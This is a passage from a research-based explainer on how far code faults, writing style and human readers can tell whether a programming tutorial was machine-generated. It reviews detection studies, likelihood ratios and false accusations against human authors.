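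A reader should therefore look up an unfamiliar package before installing it and check whether its first release is later than the tutorial. If it is, the author can't have installed the package from the registry when writing the tutorial, unless an older package with the same name has since disappeared. This check can expose an invented package even after somebody has registered the name.

### How often human-written code fails

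People published broken tutorials long before ChatGPT. In *Docable*, Mirhosseini and Parnin (2020) tried to execute more than 600 software tutorials containing nearly 15,000 code blocks. Running the commands as written gave an overall success rate of 26%. The rate roughly doubled when people annotated the steps first, but even then no tutorial ran from beginning to end. Some failures had harmless causes, such as a command that waits for user input, while others came from missing steps or files no longer available.

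Notebooks are similar to tutorials because they combine explanations, code and output in one document. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues tried to run about 864,000 public notebooks from GitHub for *A Large-Scale Study About Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019). About 24% finished without an error, and only 4% reproduced their saved results. Mismatches between the printed output and what the code produces are therefore very common in human work, although many must come from changed data, random numbers or newer software.

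These figures suggest that a failure is only weak evidence of machine generation. If 76% of human-written notebooks fail, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.3 (100 ÷ 76) even if every machine-generated one failed. A failure would then raise a 30% probability of machine generation to about 36%. Notebooks are often private working documents, so human tutorials may fail less often, but the *Docable* results suggest that they still fail often enough to make a failure weak evidence.

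How the code fails matters more than the failure itself. Some code fails only because its libraries have changed since publication, and a reader can often confirm this by installing the versions available at the time. A call to a function that never existed in any version suggests that the author didn't run the code, though the author could still be a person who typed the name from memory.

People also wrote unfinished code before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues took their human examples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from public projects that predates it. While cleaning the data, they removed 5,562 Python functions (1.2%) and 17,964 Java functions (3.6%) because the descriptions contained words such as "todo", "FIXME" or "deprecate". These percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-3.5's 14% skeleton rate, because they are based on words in descriptions rather than missing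 code. Removing those functions also made the human sample tidier than the code people actually publish.

### Tools that run the code first

These faults remain only when nobody has run the code and fixed the errors. That was a reasonable assumption about text pasted from ChatGPT in early 2023, but coding agents such as Claude Code can now run a snippet, read the error message, correct the code and try again before the author sees it. An agent that does this would catch the failed import, the rejected option and both undefined names in the example, and could copy the real output into the tutorial.

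*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports that letting models look up relevant information before answering reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system meant to prevent invented packages altogether by monitoring package names as the model writes. Churilov did not test models that could search or run code, so the rates in that study are probably too high for tutorials written with an agent.

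Other tools help the author check the code. Bhat and colleagues built dBlocks, an editor that lets writers run generated code next to the text. Sixteen people created tutorials with dBlocks and with their usual tools. They checked code as they drafted in dBlocks, but tended to leave it until the end or skip it with their usual tools. So some tutorial authors who use models do publish without running all the code, but a convenient way to run it can change that.

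An undefined function becomes weaker evidence of machine generation as agents run more of the machine-generated tutorials. Suppose, for illustration, that an undefined function appears in 20% of machine-generated tutorials that nobody ran, 2% of those that an agent ran, and 10% of human-written tutorials. If nobody runs the machine-generated ones, the likelihood ratio is 2. If agents run half of them, 11% contain an undefined function and the ratio is 1.1. If agents run nearly all of them, an undefined function becomes evidence of a human author.

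But running the code doesn't reveal an empty function like `save_report`, and an agent may have files or settings on its machine that the reader lacks. A tutorial can therefore work for the agent and still omit a step. Many human authors omit steps for the same reason.

### How machine-written code differs in style

Code that works perfectly can also look machine-written. The largest recent comparison supports the idea that human and machine-written code differ on average. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions from public Python, Java and C projects with versions that three models wrote from each function's description and first line.

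| Average per function | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Python | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| Lines of Java | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| Lines of C | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Characters in a Python function name | 13.7 | 14.8 |

The models' functions were about half as long as people's and had fewer branches. Their lengths also varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.1 lines in Python compared with 15.4 for people. When the researchers replaced all names and values with general labels, leaving only the code's structure, the models' code was more predictable than people's in all three languages.

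The researchers think the models' functions are shorter because they leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. Tutorial writers leave out the same things to keep their examples readable, so a seven-line function with no error handling is typical of both the models in this study and good tutorials, whoever wrote them. The human code also came from working software, where programmers add special cases over the years, and the models had none of that context.

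Long, descriptive names are no better as a sign. GPT-3.5's names averaged 17.6 characters in Python, but DeepSeek-Coder's averaged 13.2, slightly shorter than people's. Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took about 95% of its function names from words in the description. Asked to add a "request, response pair", it named the function `add_request_response_pair`, where the human programmer had written `append`. Many people would choose the longer name in a tutorial, where it has to make sense without the rest of a project.

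Models also differ in how they write code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had several models solve short Python problems. GPT-5 put a docstring (a description at the top of a function) in every solution, and its solutions averaged 18 lines. Grok 4 Fast included one in 17% of its solutions, which averaged seven lines. A reader who associates heavily documented code with AI might recognize GPT-5's code and miss Grok 4 Fast's.

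Warnings from code-checking software don't separate people from models either. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) ran the checker Pylint on 285,249 Python functions written by people and the same number written by each of three models. Pylint found at least one problem in 55.5% of the human functions, 38.8% of GPT-3.5's, 61.0% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 62.5% of Qwen's.

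The types of warning differed more than the totals. Nearly half of the warnings about human code were for using parts of a program that its author had marked as internal, which experienced developers often do on purpose. The models more often wrote functions that accept a value and never use it. Pylint reported about 27,000 of these unused arguments in the human code and 213,000 in Qwen's, but only 33,000 in GPT-3.5's, so an unused argument may be a modest sign of some models.

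Most of these results come from models that were old by 2026. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the checkers found defects in its code for about two-thirds of them. The researchers chose tasks that tend to cause problems, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary code. They don't report a comparable test of whether Claude's functions are as short and uniform as the older models' functions.

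### Whether programmers can see the difference

Average differences across hundreds of thousands of functions may not be visible in a single snippet. Xu and colleagues tested this with programmers who had three to five years of experience. Each saw 20 functions with all comments removed, ten written by people and ten by GPT-3.5, and decided who had written each one.

The 21 people who judged Python were right 50% of the time and the 23 who judged Java 49.75%, no better than guessing. They mistook 58.86% of the ChatGPT functions for human work and 41.59% of the human functions for ChatGPT's. A programmer's verdict of "machine" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.99 (41.14 ÷ 41.59), so it should not change a reader's estimate.

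Thirty-one of the programmers explained their choices, most often citing coding style or the logic of the code. Several mentioned long variable names or simple operations, which match real differences in the averages. Knowing the typical differences evidently wasn't enough for them to classify individual functions.

The researchers' own classifier, trained on the same collection, was right about 97% of the time on Python functions without comments, so the code contained patterns that the programmers missed. But the classifier had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples by the same model, an advantage no blog reader has.

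The test used only isolated functions from one model, whereas a tutorial also offers comments, explanations and several snippets to compare. The programmers answered in April 2023, less than half a year after ChatGPT's release. Programmers in 2026 have read far more generated code, but newer models also write differently from GPT-3.5, so accuracy could have risen or fallen since then.

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a snippet is unreliable. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed models one solution at a time and asked whether it was their own, balanced accuracy was 49% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. GPT-5 identified its own work 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, whose solutions were nearly always shorter. DeepSeek, which wrote short solutions, was right only about 30% of the time.

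### What a failed check establishes

Reading code carefully is a poor substitute for running it, even for people who know the language. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with machine-generated assertions, lines of code that test whether a result is right. The programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

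Plain-English explanations did not improve their judgment overall. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. Tutorials similarly put fluent prose beside each snippet, so a clear explanation can make a reader less likely to notice that the code is wrong.

A reader can test a tutorial by running it from the beginning in a clean environment, using the library versions it names or those current when it was published. For the security reasons above, the reader should check unfamiliar packages before installing anything. If a step still fails, the reader can look in the companion repository and any earlier parts of the series, which may contain a missing function.

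A tutorial that still fails after all this is a bad tutorial, whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it. The reader can confidently report the undefined function or the wrong total to the author without also claiming that the tutorial was machine-generated, which the same evidence can't support.

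## How well people can tell

Readers can't tell from faults in the code whether a person or a machine wrote a tutorial, so most judge the prose. In tests, some groups of readers do no better than guessing and others are nearly always right. The results depend heavily on who the readers are and what the researchers ask them to do.

### Early results near chance

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues gave 780 online workers five short texts each. The texts were stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and others by OpenAI's GPT-2 or the newer GPT-3. The workers correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a text 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%.

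The workers' explanations often contradicted each other. For example, they disagreed about whether spelling mistakes, formality and clarity were evidence of a human author or a machine. They also commented on form, such as grammar and style, nearly twice as often as on content, even though GPT-3 already wrote fluently.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) examined how people decide whether a text is AI-generated. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged job, dating and Airbnb host profiles. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50% to 52%. It stayed in that range when the researchers paid participants for correct answers and when participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

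The participants still agreed with each other slightly more often than expected by chance, so they probably shared some mistaken ideas. The researchers identified these ideas by comparing the features that made people suspect a profile was machine-generated with the features that machine-generated profiles actually had.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to suggest | What it did suggest |
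|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | Machine | Human |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | Machine | Human |
| First-person pronouns or mentions of family | Human | Neither |

A separate group, asked only to mark problems in the text, marked 12.7% of machine-generated profiles and 7.1% of human-written ones as repetitive, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Jakesch and colleagues tried a rule that labeled a profile machine-generated if at least one in three of these raters had marked it as repetitive or nonsensical. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged authorship directly. People could evidently see the useful signs but gave too much weight to the misleading ones.

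The mistakes were predictable enough to exploit. When the researchers selected machine-generated profiles with features that people associate with human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

These experiments took place before ChatGPT's release, when few participants could have read much machine-generated text. They are good evidence about inexperienced readers, but not about people who now work with chatbots every day.

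### Readers who write with models

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested how well such people can identify machine-generated articles. The researchers took 150 articles of up to about 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and *Scientific American*. They gave a model each article's title, subtitle and approximate length and had it write a counterpart. Readers judged the 300 articles one at a time, in five experiments of 60 articles each.

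Nine people took part in the first experiment, which used articles by GPT-4o. Four of them didn't use language models for writing. On average, they caught 56.7% of the machine-generated articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The other five, who often used models for writing or editing, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3% to 4%.

The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers chose the experts. One came from the original group of five readers. To find more, the researchers recruited ten people with a similar background and tested them on five difficult articles. Five passed, and four of those met the requirement for staying in the study by judging at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. The first experiment therefore reports the scores of people selected partly for those scores. Frequent use of models for writing also doesn't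 guarantee success, since six of the ten recruits did not qualify.

The remaining four experiments are a fairer test because the experts had not seen those articles before the selection. The table shows the results of all five.

| Machine-generated articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by individual experts | Human articles wrongly flagged by individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 0–7% |
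| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23% |

The experts' majority vote missed one of the 150 machine-generated articles, a piece by o1-pro about the search for a hidden planet, and flagged none of the 150 human ones. With only 150 human articles tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. In the last four experiments, an individual expert caught 85.5% of the machine-generated articles on average and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 14. If 30% of articles were machine-generated, one expert's verdict of "machine" would raise the probability that an article was machine-generated from 30% to 86%, while a non-expert's would raise it only to 32%.

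### What the experts noticed

The experts explained each decision in a paragraph, and the researchers had GPT-4o sort the reasons into categories, with some explanations falling into several. The percentages include explanations for wrong decisions and reasons for thinking the author was human, so they show how often the experts mentioned a feature, not how reliable it was.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with a machine |
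|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Favored words such as "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", groups of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes, few dashes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, unsurprising writing |
| Quotes | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Explaining too much |
| Formatting | 15.0% | Very consistent headings and paragraphs |
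| Conclusions | 13.1% | Neat, optimistic summaries |
| Formality | 12.3% | Few contractions and little slang |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | The same invented names in many articles |
| Tone | 9.3% | Always neutral or positive |
| Introductions | 7.3% | Generic openings |
| Factuality | 7.2% | Invented or inconsistent facts |
| Topics | 3.1% | Avoidance of dark subjects |

Non-experts used some of the same categories as the experts, but differently. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine, whereas the experts knew particular words that models overuse. They expected people to write more correctly than models, while the experts knew that human authors make more mistakes. They also flagged many human articles as machine-generated because the tone was neutral.

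Even the best-known clues could mislead the experts. When they wrongly flagged a human-written article as machine-generated, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the author had used "crucial" or "delve". They also tended to see dashes as a sign of a human author, whereas the em dash later became known as a sign of machine writing.

Knowing one model's vocabulary didn't always help people recognize another model's writing. One expert, who relied heavily on words that models favor and had never used Claude, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's. The same expert mistook none of the human articles for machine-generated ones in the first experiment, but 30% in the second. Three other experts without experience of Claude still caught nearly all of its articles.

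The largest failure came from an expert who relied on informality as a clue. This expert caught every Claude article and 93% of the paraphrased ones, but only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, which used contractions and colloquial language more freely. For the final experiment, the researchers compiled a guide from the experts' clues and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The same expert then judged all 30 machine-generated articles to be human. The expert mentioned formality in none of the explanations from the second and third experiments, but in 83.3% of those from the last.

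The other four still caught 87% to 100% of the articles in that experiment. They looked for different things, such as the flow of an article or whether its quotations sounded natural, so instructions that fooled one didn't fool the rest. This also explains why the majority vote did better than most individuals.

Five experts are too few to show how well frequent users in general would do. The articles came from professional newsrooms and magazines with editors, and the models date from 2024. As far as the researchers knew, every article was either entirely human or entirely machine-generated, so the experiments didn't test articles that an engineer had drafted and a chatbot had polished. Some clues, such as expert quotes and names like "Dr. Emily Carter", would also rarely appear in a tutorial on a topic like CSV files.

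### High accuracy across nine languages

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also found that experienced readers do well. Nineteen researchers and students who work with language models judged texts from 16 collections in nine languages, and their average accuracy was 87.6%.

For most collections, the readers saw a human text and a machine-generated one side by side and had to pick the human one. For two collections, they judged texts one at a time. Accuracy was 80.0% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. The only English collection consisted of peer reviews. After seeing some labeled examples, one undergraduate compared 400 pairs of reviews and picked correctly 99.8% of the time.

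Layout may have made the comparisons easier, because the machine-generated texts often had bullet points and Markdown while many human texts were plain blocks. Wang and colleagues suggest this difference may come from how they collected and converted the human texts. Formatting would be a weaker clue on a programming blog.

The readers then wrote new prompts that told the models to include specific details, vary the structure and avoid bullet points. Accuracy fell to 72.5% on the 13 collections they judged again. This is still well above chance, but the drop suggests that a good part of the readers' original accuracy depended on how the models responded to ordinary prompts.

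### A review that found mostly chance results

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026 and reached a much less favorable conclusion. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were reliably above 50%. The review did not include either of the two studies of experienced readers described above.

The review's test for "reliably above 50%" is very demanding for small studies. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval for each estimate, using the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each rater had judged. This treats a person who judged 50 texts as if they had made a single judgment. For the whole interval to lie above 50%, the average accuracy has to exceed

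0.5 + 0.98 ÷ √(number of raters)

| Raters | Average accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible, even with a perfect score |
| 5 | 94% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 60 | 63% |
| 576 | 54% |

Seven of the text studies had eight raters or fewer. In one of them, two admissions reviewers for a physical therapy program recognized machine-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The interval for their accuracy runs from about 33% to 100%, so the study doesn't count as above chance. A study in which five medical professionals were 78% accurate on radiology reports doesn't count either.

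Using the total number of judgments instead would give an interval that describes only the raters in the study. For example, two raters who judged 50 statements each and got 98% right would have an interval of about 93% to 99%. An interval for raters in general must also account for how much individual scores vary, but Ramos didn't have those scores because most of the studies reported only a combined accuracy.

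The method therefore hides some good performances, but it isn't the reason for the low averages. In 17 of the 30 studies, the original researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. Readers of medical school applications were right 56% of the time, surgeons judging full research manuscripts 54%, and trainee teachers judging school essays 49.9%. The weighted average for essays, manuscripts and application statements together was 58%.

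Many of these people were experts in the subject of the text. But a surgeon may know a great deal about surgery and still be unfamiliar with how the model writes. Similarly, a senior Python developer has no obvious advantage in telling whether a person or a model wrote an explanation of a Python loop.

Ramos also searched only one database, which may not cover all computer science conferences and preprints, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. The review is good evidence that ordinary readers and subject experts usually do poorly, but it can't rule out a smaller group who do well.

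### Why the results differ

Experience explains part of the disagreement, but only some kinds of experience help. One of the four non-experts in the study by Russell and colleagues worked in finance and used chatbots daily, though not for writing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, asked 254 Czech speakers how often they used language models and found no connection with accuracy. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) also reports that familiarity with models didn't help people spot fake product reviews. Editing machine-generated text probably teaches more than asking a chatbot questions, because an editor has to pay attention to the wording, but the studies don't test this explanation directly.

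Longer texts give an experienced reader more evidence. The articles in the experiments with the five experts averaged roughly 600 to 800 words, while Clark and Milička and their colleagues used passages of about 100 words. The Arabic tweets, on which accuracy was 50.1%, were shorter still. But length alone isn't enough, since the surgeons who scored 54% were judging manuscripts of about 2,500 words.

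Genre also affects accuracy. For Vietnamese texts, Wang and colleagues report 80.3% accuracy on news but 50.7% on Wikipedia articles, even though the reader saw texts in pairs in both cases. They suggest that models imitate Wikipedia especially well because they were trained on so much of it. Machine-written explanations of a popular Python library may be similarly hard to distinguish from human ones, since models have also been trained on many explanations of this kind.

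People can also get better at spotting a machine when they expect one. One of the review's two above-chance text results came from conversations in which participants knew that their partner might be a chatbot. They identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for participants who had no warning. Participants in nearly every other experiment were asked to look for machine-generated text, so the results may overestimate how often someone would notice it when opening a tutorial just to fix an error.

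The choice between pairs and single texts is easier to put into numbers. With a pair, the reader only has to decide which text seems more machine-like, and knows that exactly one of them is. With a single text, the reader has to decide how machine-like is too machine-like. A standard model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, connects the two tasks:

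single-text accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pair accuracy) ÷ √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. The model assumes that readers' impressions of human and machine-generated texts form two bell curves of equal width, and that the reader sets the cutoff halfway between them.

| Result for pairs | Estimated accuracy for single texts |
|---|---|
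| 55% | 54% |
| 65% | 61% |
| 81% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% |

Judging texts in pairs therefore makes a moderate difference, but too small a one to explain the whole gap between 50% and 90%. Another of Wang's tests supports this. Three readers judged pairs of Chinese student essays with 97% accuracy, even though both, one or neither could be machine-generated, so they couldn't just pick the more machine-like essay.

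### Practice with feedback

People can improve if they find out when they are wrong, although not every study finds this. Clark and colleagues tried three short forms of training: written advice, three labeled examples with explanations, and three pairs to compare. Only the labeled examples significantly improved accuracy, to 55%, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Immediate feedback didn't help in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.

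Participants in a Czech experiment did better when they got feedback as they went. Milička and colleagues cut passages of about 100 words from a varied collection of Czech texts and had GPT-4o continue the same originals. Each participant judged 17 pairs of human and machine passages. Those told the answer after every pair averaged 65.1% correct, and those told their results only at the end averaged 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next, while without it they did not change significantly.

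The feedback seems to have worked by correcting two mistaken assumptions. Participants found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was human-written. Those without feedback also expected a machine to write in a formal, carefully prepared and highly cohesive style. Participants with feedback relied less on both assumptions. Good tutorials are often written in that style, so these assumptions could easily mislead blog readers too.

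Blog readers rarely learn whether a tutorial they suspected was in fact machine-generated. Years of reading programming blogs can therefore strengthen a mistaken rule as easily as a good one. An editor who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that the draft is machine-generated, which may be one reason why people who write with models did so well.

Tiredness may make people less accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants couldn't distinguish human-written from machine-generated news, and accuracy declined after about 30 items. But participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, an average of about two each, so the decline reflects the few people who continued that long.

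### Confidence without accuracy

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The four non-experts in the first experiment by Russell and colleagues rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The experts, who made far fewer mistakes, rated theirs only slightly higher, at 4.39. The online workers who judged GPT-3's texts did no better than chance, yet they chose "definitely human" or "definitely machine" about half the time.

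In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, participants were much more confident than accurate, and their confidence did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. Their confidence fell during the task, while their accuracy improved slightly.

The Czech participants without feedback were least accurate when they chose the highest of seven confidence levels, where they were right less than half the time. The group with feedback was just as confident on average, but its most confident answers were usually correct. So when a commenter declares that a tutorial is "obviously ChatGPT", knowing whether they have ever checked such judgments is more useful than knowing how sure they are.

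### Writers who expect a check

People who expect suspicion might write differently. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. About half saw a notice that detection software would analyze their text. Judges then had to decide which of two pieces, one from each group, was "written by a human". In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

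This result is little evidence of how well people recognize machine-generated text, because both writers had used the same chatbot. Most writers copied its text almost word for word. Their similarity scores averaged 0.978 for unwarned writers and 0.953 for warned ones, where 1 means an exact copy of a chatbot reply. Tabach found no measurable difference in style between the groups and suggests that the judges noticed something the measurements didn't capture.

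The evidence for that is weak. Tabach's significance test treats all 1,999 choices as independent, but they concern only 41 pieces, each of which appeared in nearly 100 comparisons on average. If the warned group happened to include two or three unusually appealing pieces, those pieces alone could produce the whole difference. The abstract describes the assignment to groups as random, but Tabach alternated between the groups by participant number.

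Outside such experiments, many people who paste chatbot text may make little effort to hide it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for machine-generated answers to an online survey. They suspected 17.9% of the responses, and their judgments mostly matched the study's other detection methods. The researchers think the raters succeeded mainly because respondents weren't trying to evade detection, and expect this success may not last.

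### The evidence closest to tutorials

None of these studies tests programming tutorials. The closest is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), which compares ChatGPT's answers with people's answers on Stack Overflow. Like tutorials, these answers often combine an explanation with code.

The researchers recruited 12 people with programming experience, mostly students, and gave them 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. For each question, participants saw one answer by a human and one by ChatGPT, in random order and with the same fonts and code formatting. They could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They rated both answers, then said which one they thought was ChatGPT's.

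Across 56 pairs, the 12 participants picked the right one 80.75% of the time. Six of them seldom or never used ChatGPT, so the task evidently didn't require much experience with it. In interviews afterward, participants described what had helped them choose.

| Clue | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Casual or formal language | 10 of 12 |
| Length | 7 of 12 |
| Writing style, such as a header, body and summary | 6 of 12 |
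| Unexpected or impossible errors | 5 of 12 |
| Tricks and insights that come from experience | 5 of 12 |

Several of these clues would be weaker in a tutorial. People often answer questions on Stack Overflow quickly and informally, with phrases such as "btw" and "I guess". In a larger comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, filler words were 83% less common in ChatGPT's answers than in people's. A person writing a tutorial usually has more time to edit and less reason to sound casual. Length is useful only when there is a second text on the same subject to compare.

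The task may also have been easier than it would be now because ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used news-like content instead of code, participants recognized machine-generated text 58.6% of the time when it was false, but only 44.6% when it was true. A correct tutorial by a newer model could therefore be harder to recognize than ChatGPT's answers from 2023.

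An accuracy of 80.75% on pairs corresponds to about 73% on single texts under the signal detection formula. If readers made both kinds of mistake equally often, their verdict of "machine" would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If 30% of texts were machine-generated, that verdict would raise the probability that a text was machine-generated to 54%, so a programmer who made it would be wrong nearly half the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 people.

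Recipes are also step-by-step instructions, and the online workers in the study by Clark and colleagues judged them correctly 50% of the time. They called about a third of the recipes machine-generated, whether GPT-3 or a person had written them. Like many installation guides, recipes use short commands and leave little room for personal style. But GPT-3 is an old model, and the workers had no special experience.

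Readers of technical books are the most similar to readers of tutorials and blog posts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which buyers of books about AI and machine learning suspect that a model wrote the book. These buyers may well use models every day, but the researchers don't establish whether their suspicions are correct.

Since there is no study on tutorials, readers can test themselves with about 20 tutorials from before November 2022 and a chatbot's version of each, written from the same title and at a similar length. The subjects should have changed little since then, or outdated library versions will reveal which tutorials people wrote. A colleague puts all 40 into the same format and shuffles them, and the reader then judges them one at a time.

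A reader who catches 14 of the 20 machine-generated tutorials and wrongly flags 4 of the 20 human ones has an estimated likelihood ratio of 3.5. With so few texts, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 9. Even so, reviewing the mistakes afterward gives the reader feedback that ordinary reading doesn't.

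## Why human-written posts get flagged

Readers and detectors both flag human-written posts, but for different reasons. A reader may suspect a post because it is dull, its tone seems wrong for the site, or it contains a word that chatbots favor. A detector reacts to statistical patterns, such as predictable wording, that appear in some people's writing as well as in a model's. Most of the evidence comes from Wikipedia, book reviews, exam essays and Reddit. The main case among programmers is a 2023 dispute at Stack Overflow over how many users suspended for posting ChatGPT answers were innocent.

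### Contradictory reasons for suspicion

Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared the reasons two groups give for calling a text AI-generated. The first group was high school and college students in Vermont, who filled in 74 surveys between June and October 2026. The second was editors of the English-language Wikipedia, who can tag a suspicious page with a warning banner and add a reason. They placed 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026 and gave a reason for 6,046 of them.

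Over 90% of the survey respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written a text, but the signs they listed often contradicted each other.

| Some respondents' sign of AI | Other respondents' sign of AI |
|---|---|
| Flowery or advanced language | Plain, basic language |
| Long, detailed sentences | Short, punchy sentences |
| Mistakes | No mistakes |
| Too friendly | Too formal |

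One student mentioned both extremely formal grammar and frequent grammatical errors as signs of AI. If both mistakes and the lack of them count as signs, any text could be flagged.

The students agreed more about neutrality, associating AI with writing that has no opinions or emotion. Wikipedia editors most consistently gave the opposite reason, that a page was promotional, opinionated or "too enthusiastic".

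Morgenstern and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between a text and its setting. Readers suspect text that breaks the setting's norms. Taking no position seems insincere among friends, for example, and praise stands out in an encyclopedia, which is supposed to be neutral. The reasons people gave fit this account, because they often called a text "too detailed" or "overly friendly" for its context, and neither detail nor friendliness is a fault in itself.

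An impersonal explanation is normal in reference documentation but can look odd on a personal programming blog, where readers expect opinions and stories about what went wrong. If an engineer who has spent ten years writing documentation starts a blog in the same style, readers might suspect that the posts are machine-generated.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how often the students or the editors were right. Both groups could be right despite disagreeing, since chatbots may well give bland answers to personal questions and also write promotional encyclopedia articles. In that case, each group has learned to recognize a real chatbot habit from the texts it sees, but it would be a mistake to apply a sign from one setting in another.

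Calling a post machine-generated can be a way to dismiss it. The survey included an exchange about ghosting in which one person answers a nuanced comment with "this feels very chatgpt". Many students attributed the remark to features such as dashes, but others thought the speaker wanted to dismiss the comment or end the discussion. A similar remark under a tutorial may mean only that the commenter didn't like the tutorial.

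### Suspicion by reference

Wikipedia editors' reasons for flagging text as AI-generated referred less and less to the text itself. In December 2025, roughly 80% of the reasons mentioned a feature of the text, such as its vocabulary or structure. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, while more than 80% referred to an outside resource. Until the spring, that resource was nearly always Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing. From July, it was usually the noticeboard where WikiProject AI Cleanup coordinates its work. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard, 1,475 contained nothing else.

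A short reason isn't necessarily careless, since a link can save an editor from repeating a long discussion. But a later reader may count the banner and the noticeboard as two pieces of evidence when one only repeats the other, and the page's author has nothing specific to answer.

Three editors placed about 70% of the 11,882 tags, so the tags don't represent 11,882 independent judgments either. When Morgenstern and colleagues excluded those three to check whether they were responsible for the trend, giving only a link as the reason still became common, but about two months later. This suggests that other editors copied the habit from the most active ones.

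Tutorials have no such noticeboard, but suspicion can spread among their readers in a similar way. If one commenter calls a blog machine-generated and others link to the comment, ten accusations may all be based on one person's reading of the blog.

### Accusations against books older than ChatGPT

The clearest false positives are accusations against texts too old for a chatbot to have written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* includes two. One reviewer suggested in 2024 that AI had generated most of a 2018 book, and another wrote in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT.

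The study covers 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars for 78 bestsellers. A language model scored the reviews and identified 38 that seemed to accuse a book of being written by AI, but two of them did not. One of the two, from 2018, suggested that the author had not personally written the book, which at that time meant a human ghostwriter.

At least two of the remaining 36 accusations are therefore false. There may be more, because most of the books in the sample came out after ChatGPT, so their publication dates can't rule out its use. An archived copy that predates ChatGPT can likewise show that an accusation against an old tutorial is false.

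Both of these accusations came from a lone reviewer. The study calls such cases "ambient suspicion", in which reviewers use "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. Seven of the 36 accusations included no evidence.

An accusation is more credible when several reviewers make it and point to something specific. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and for four of them reviewers also cited concrete evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. One self-published book about making money with ChatGPT drew accusations in 9 of its 18 critical reviews.

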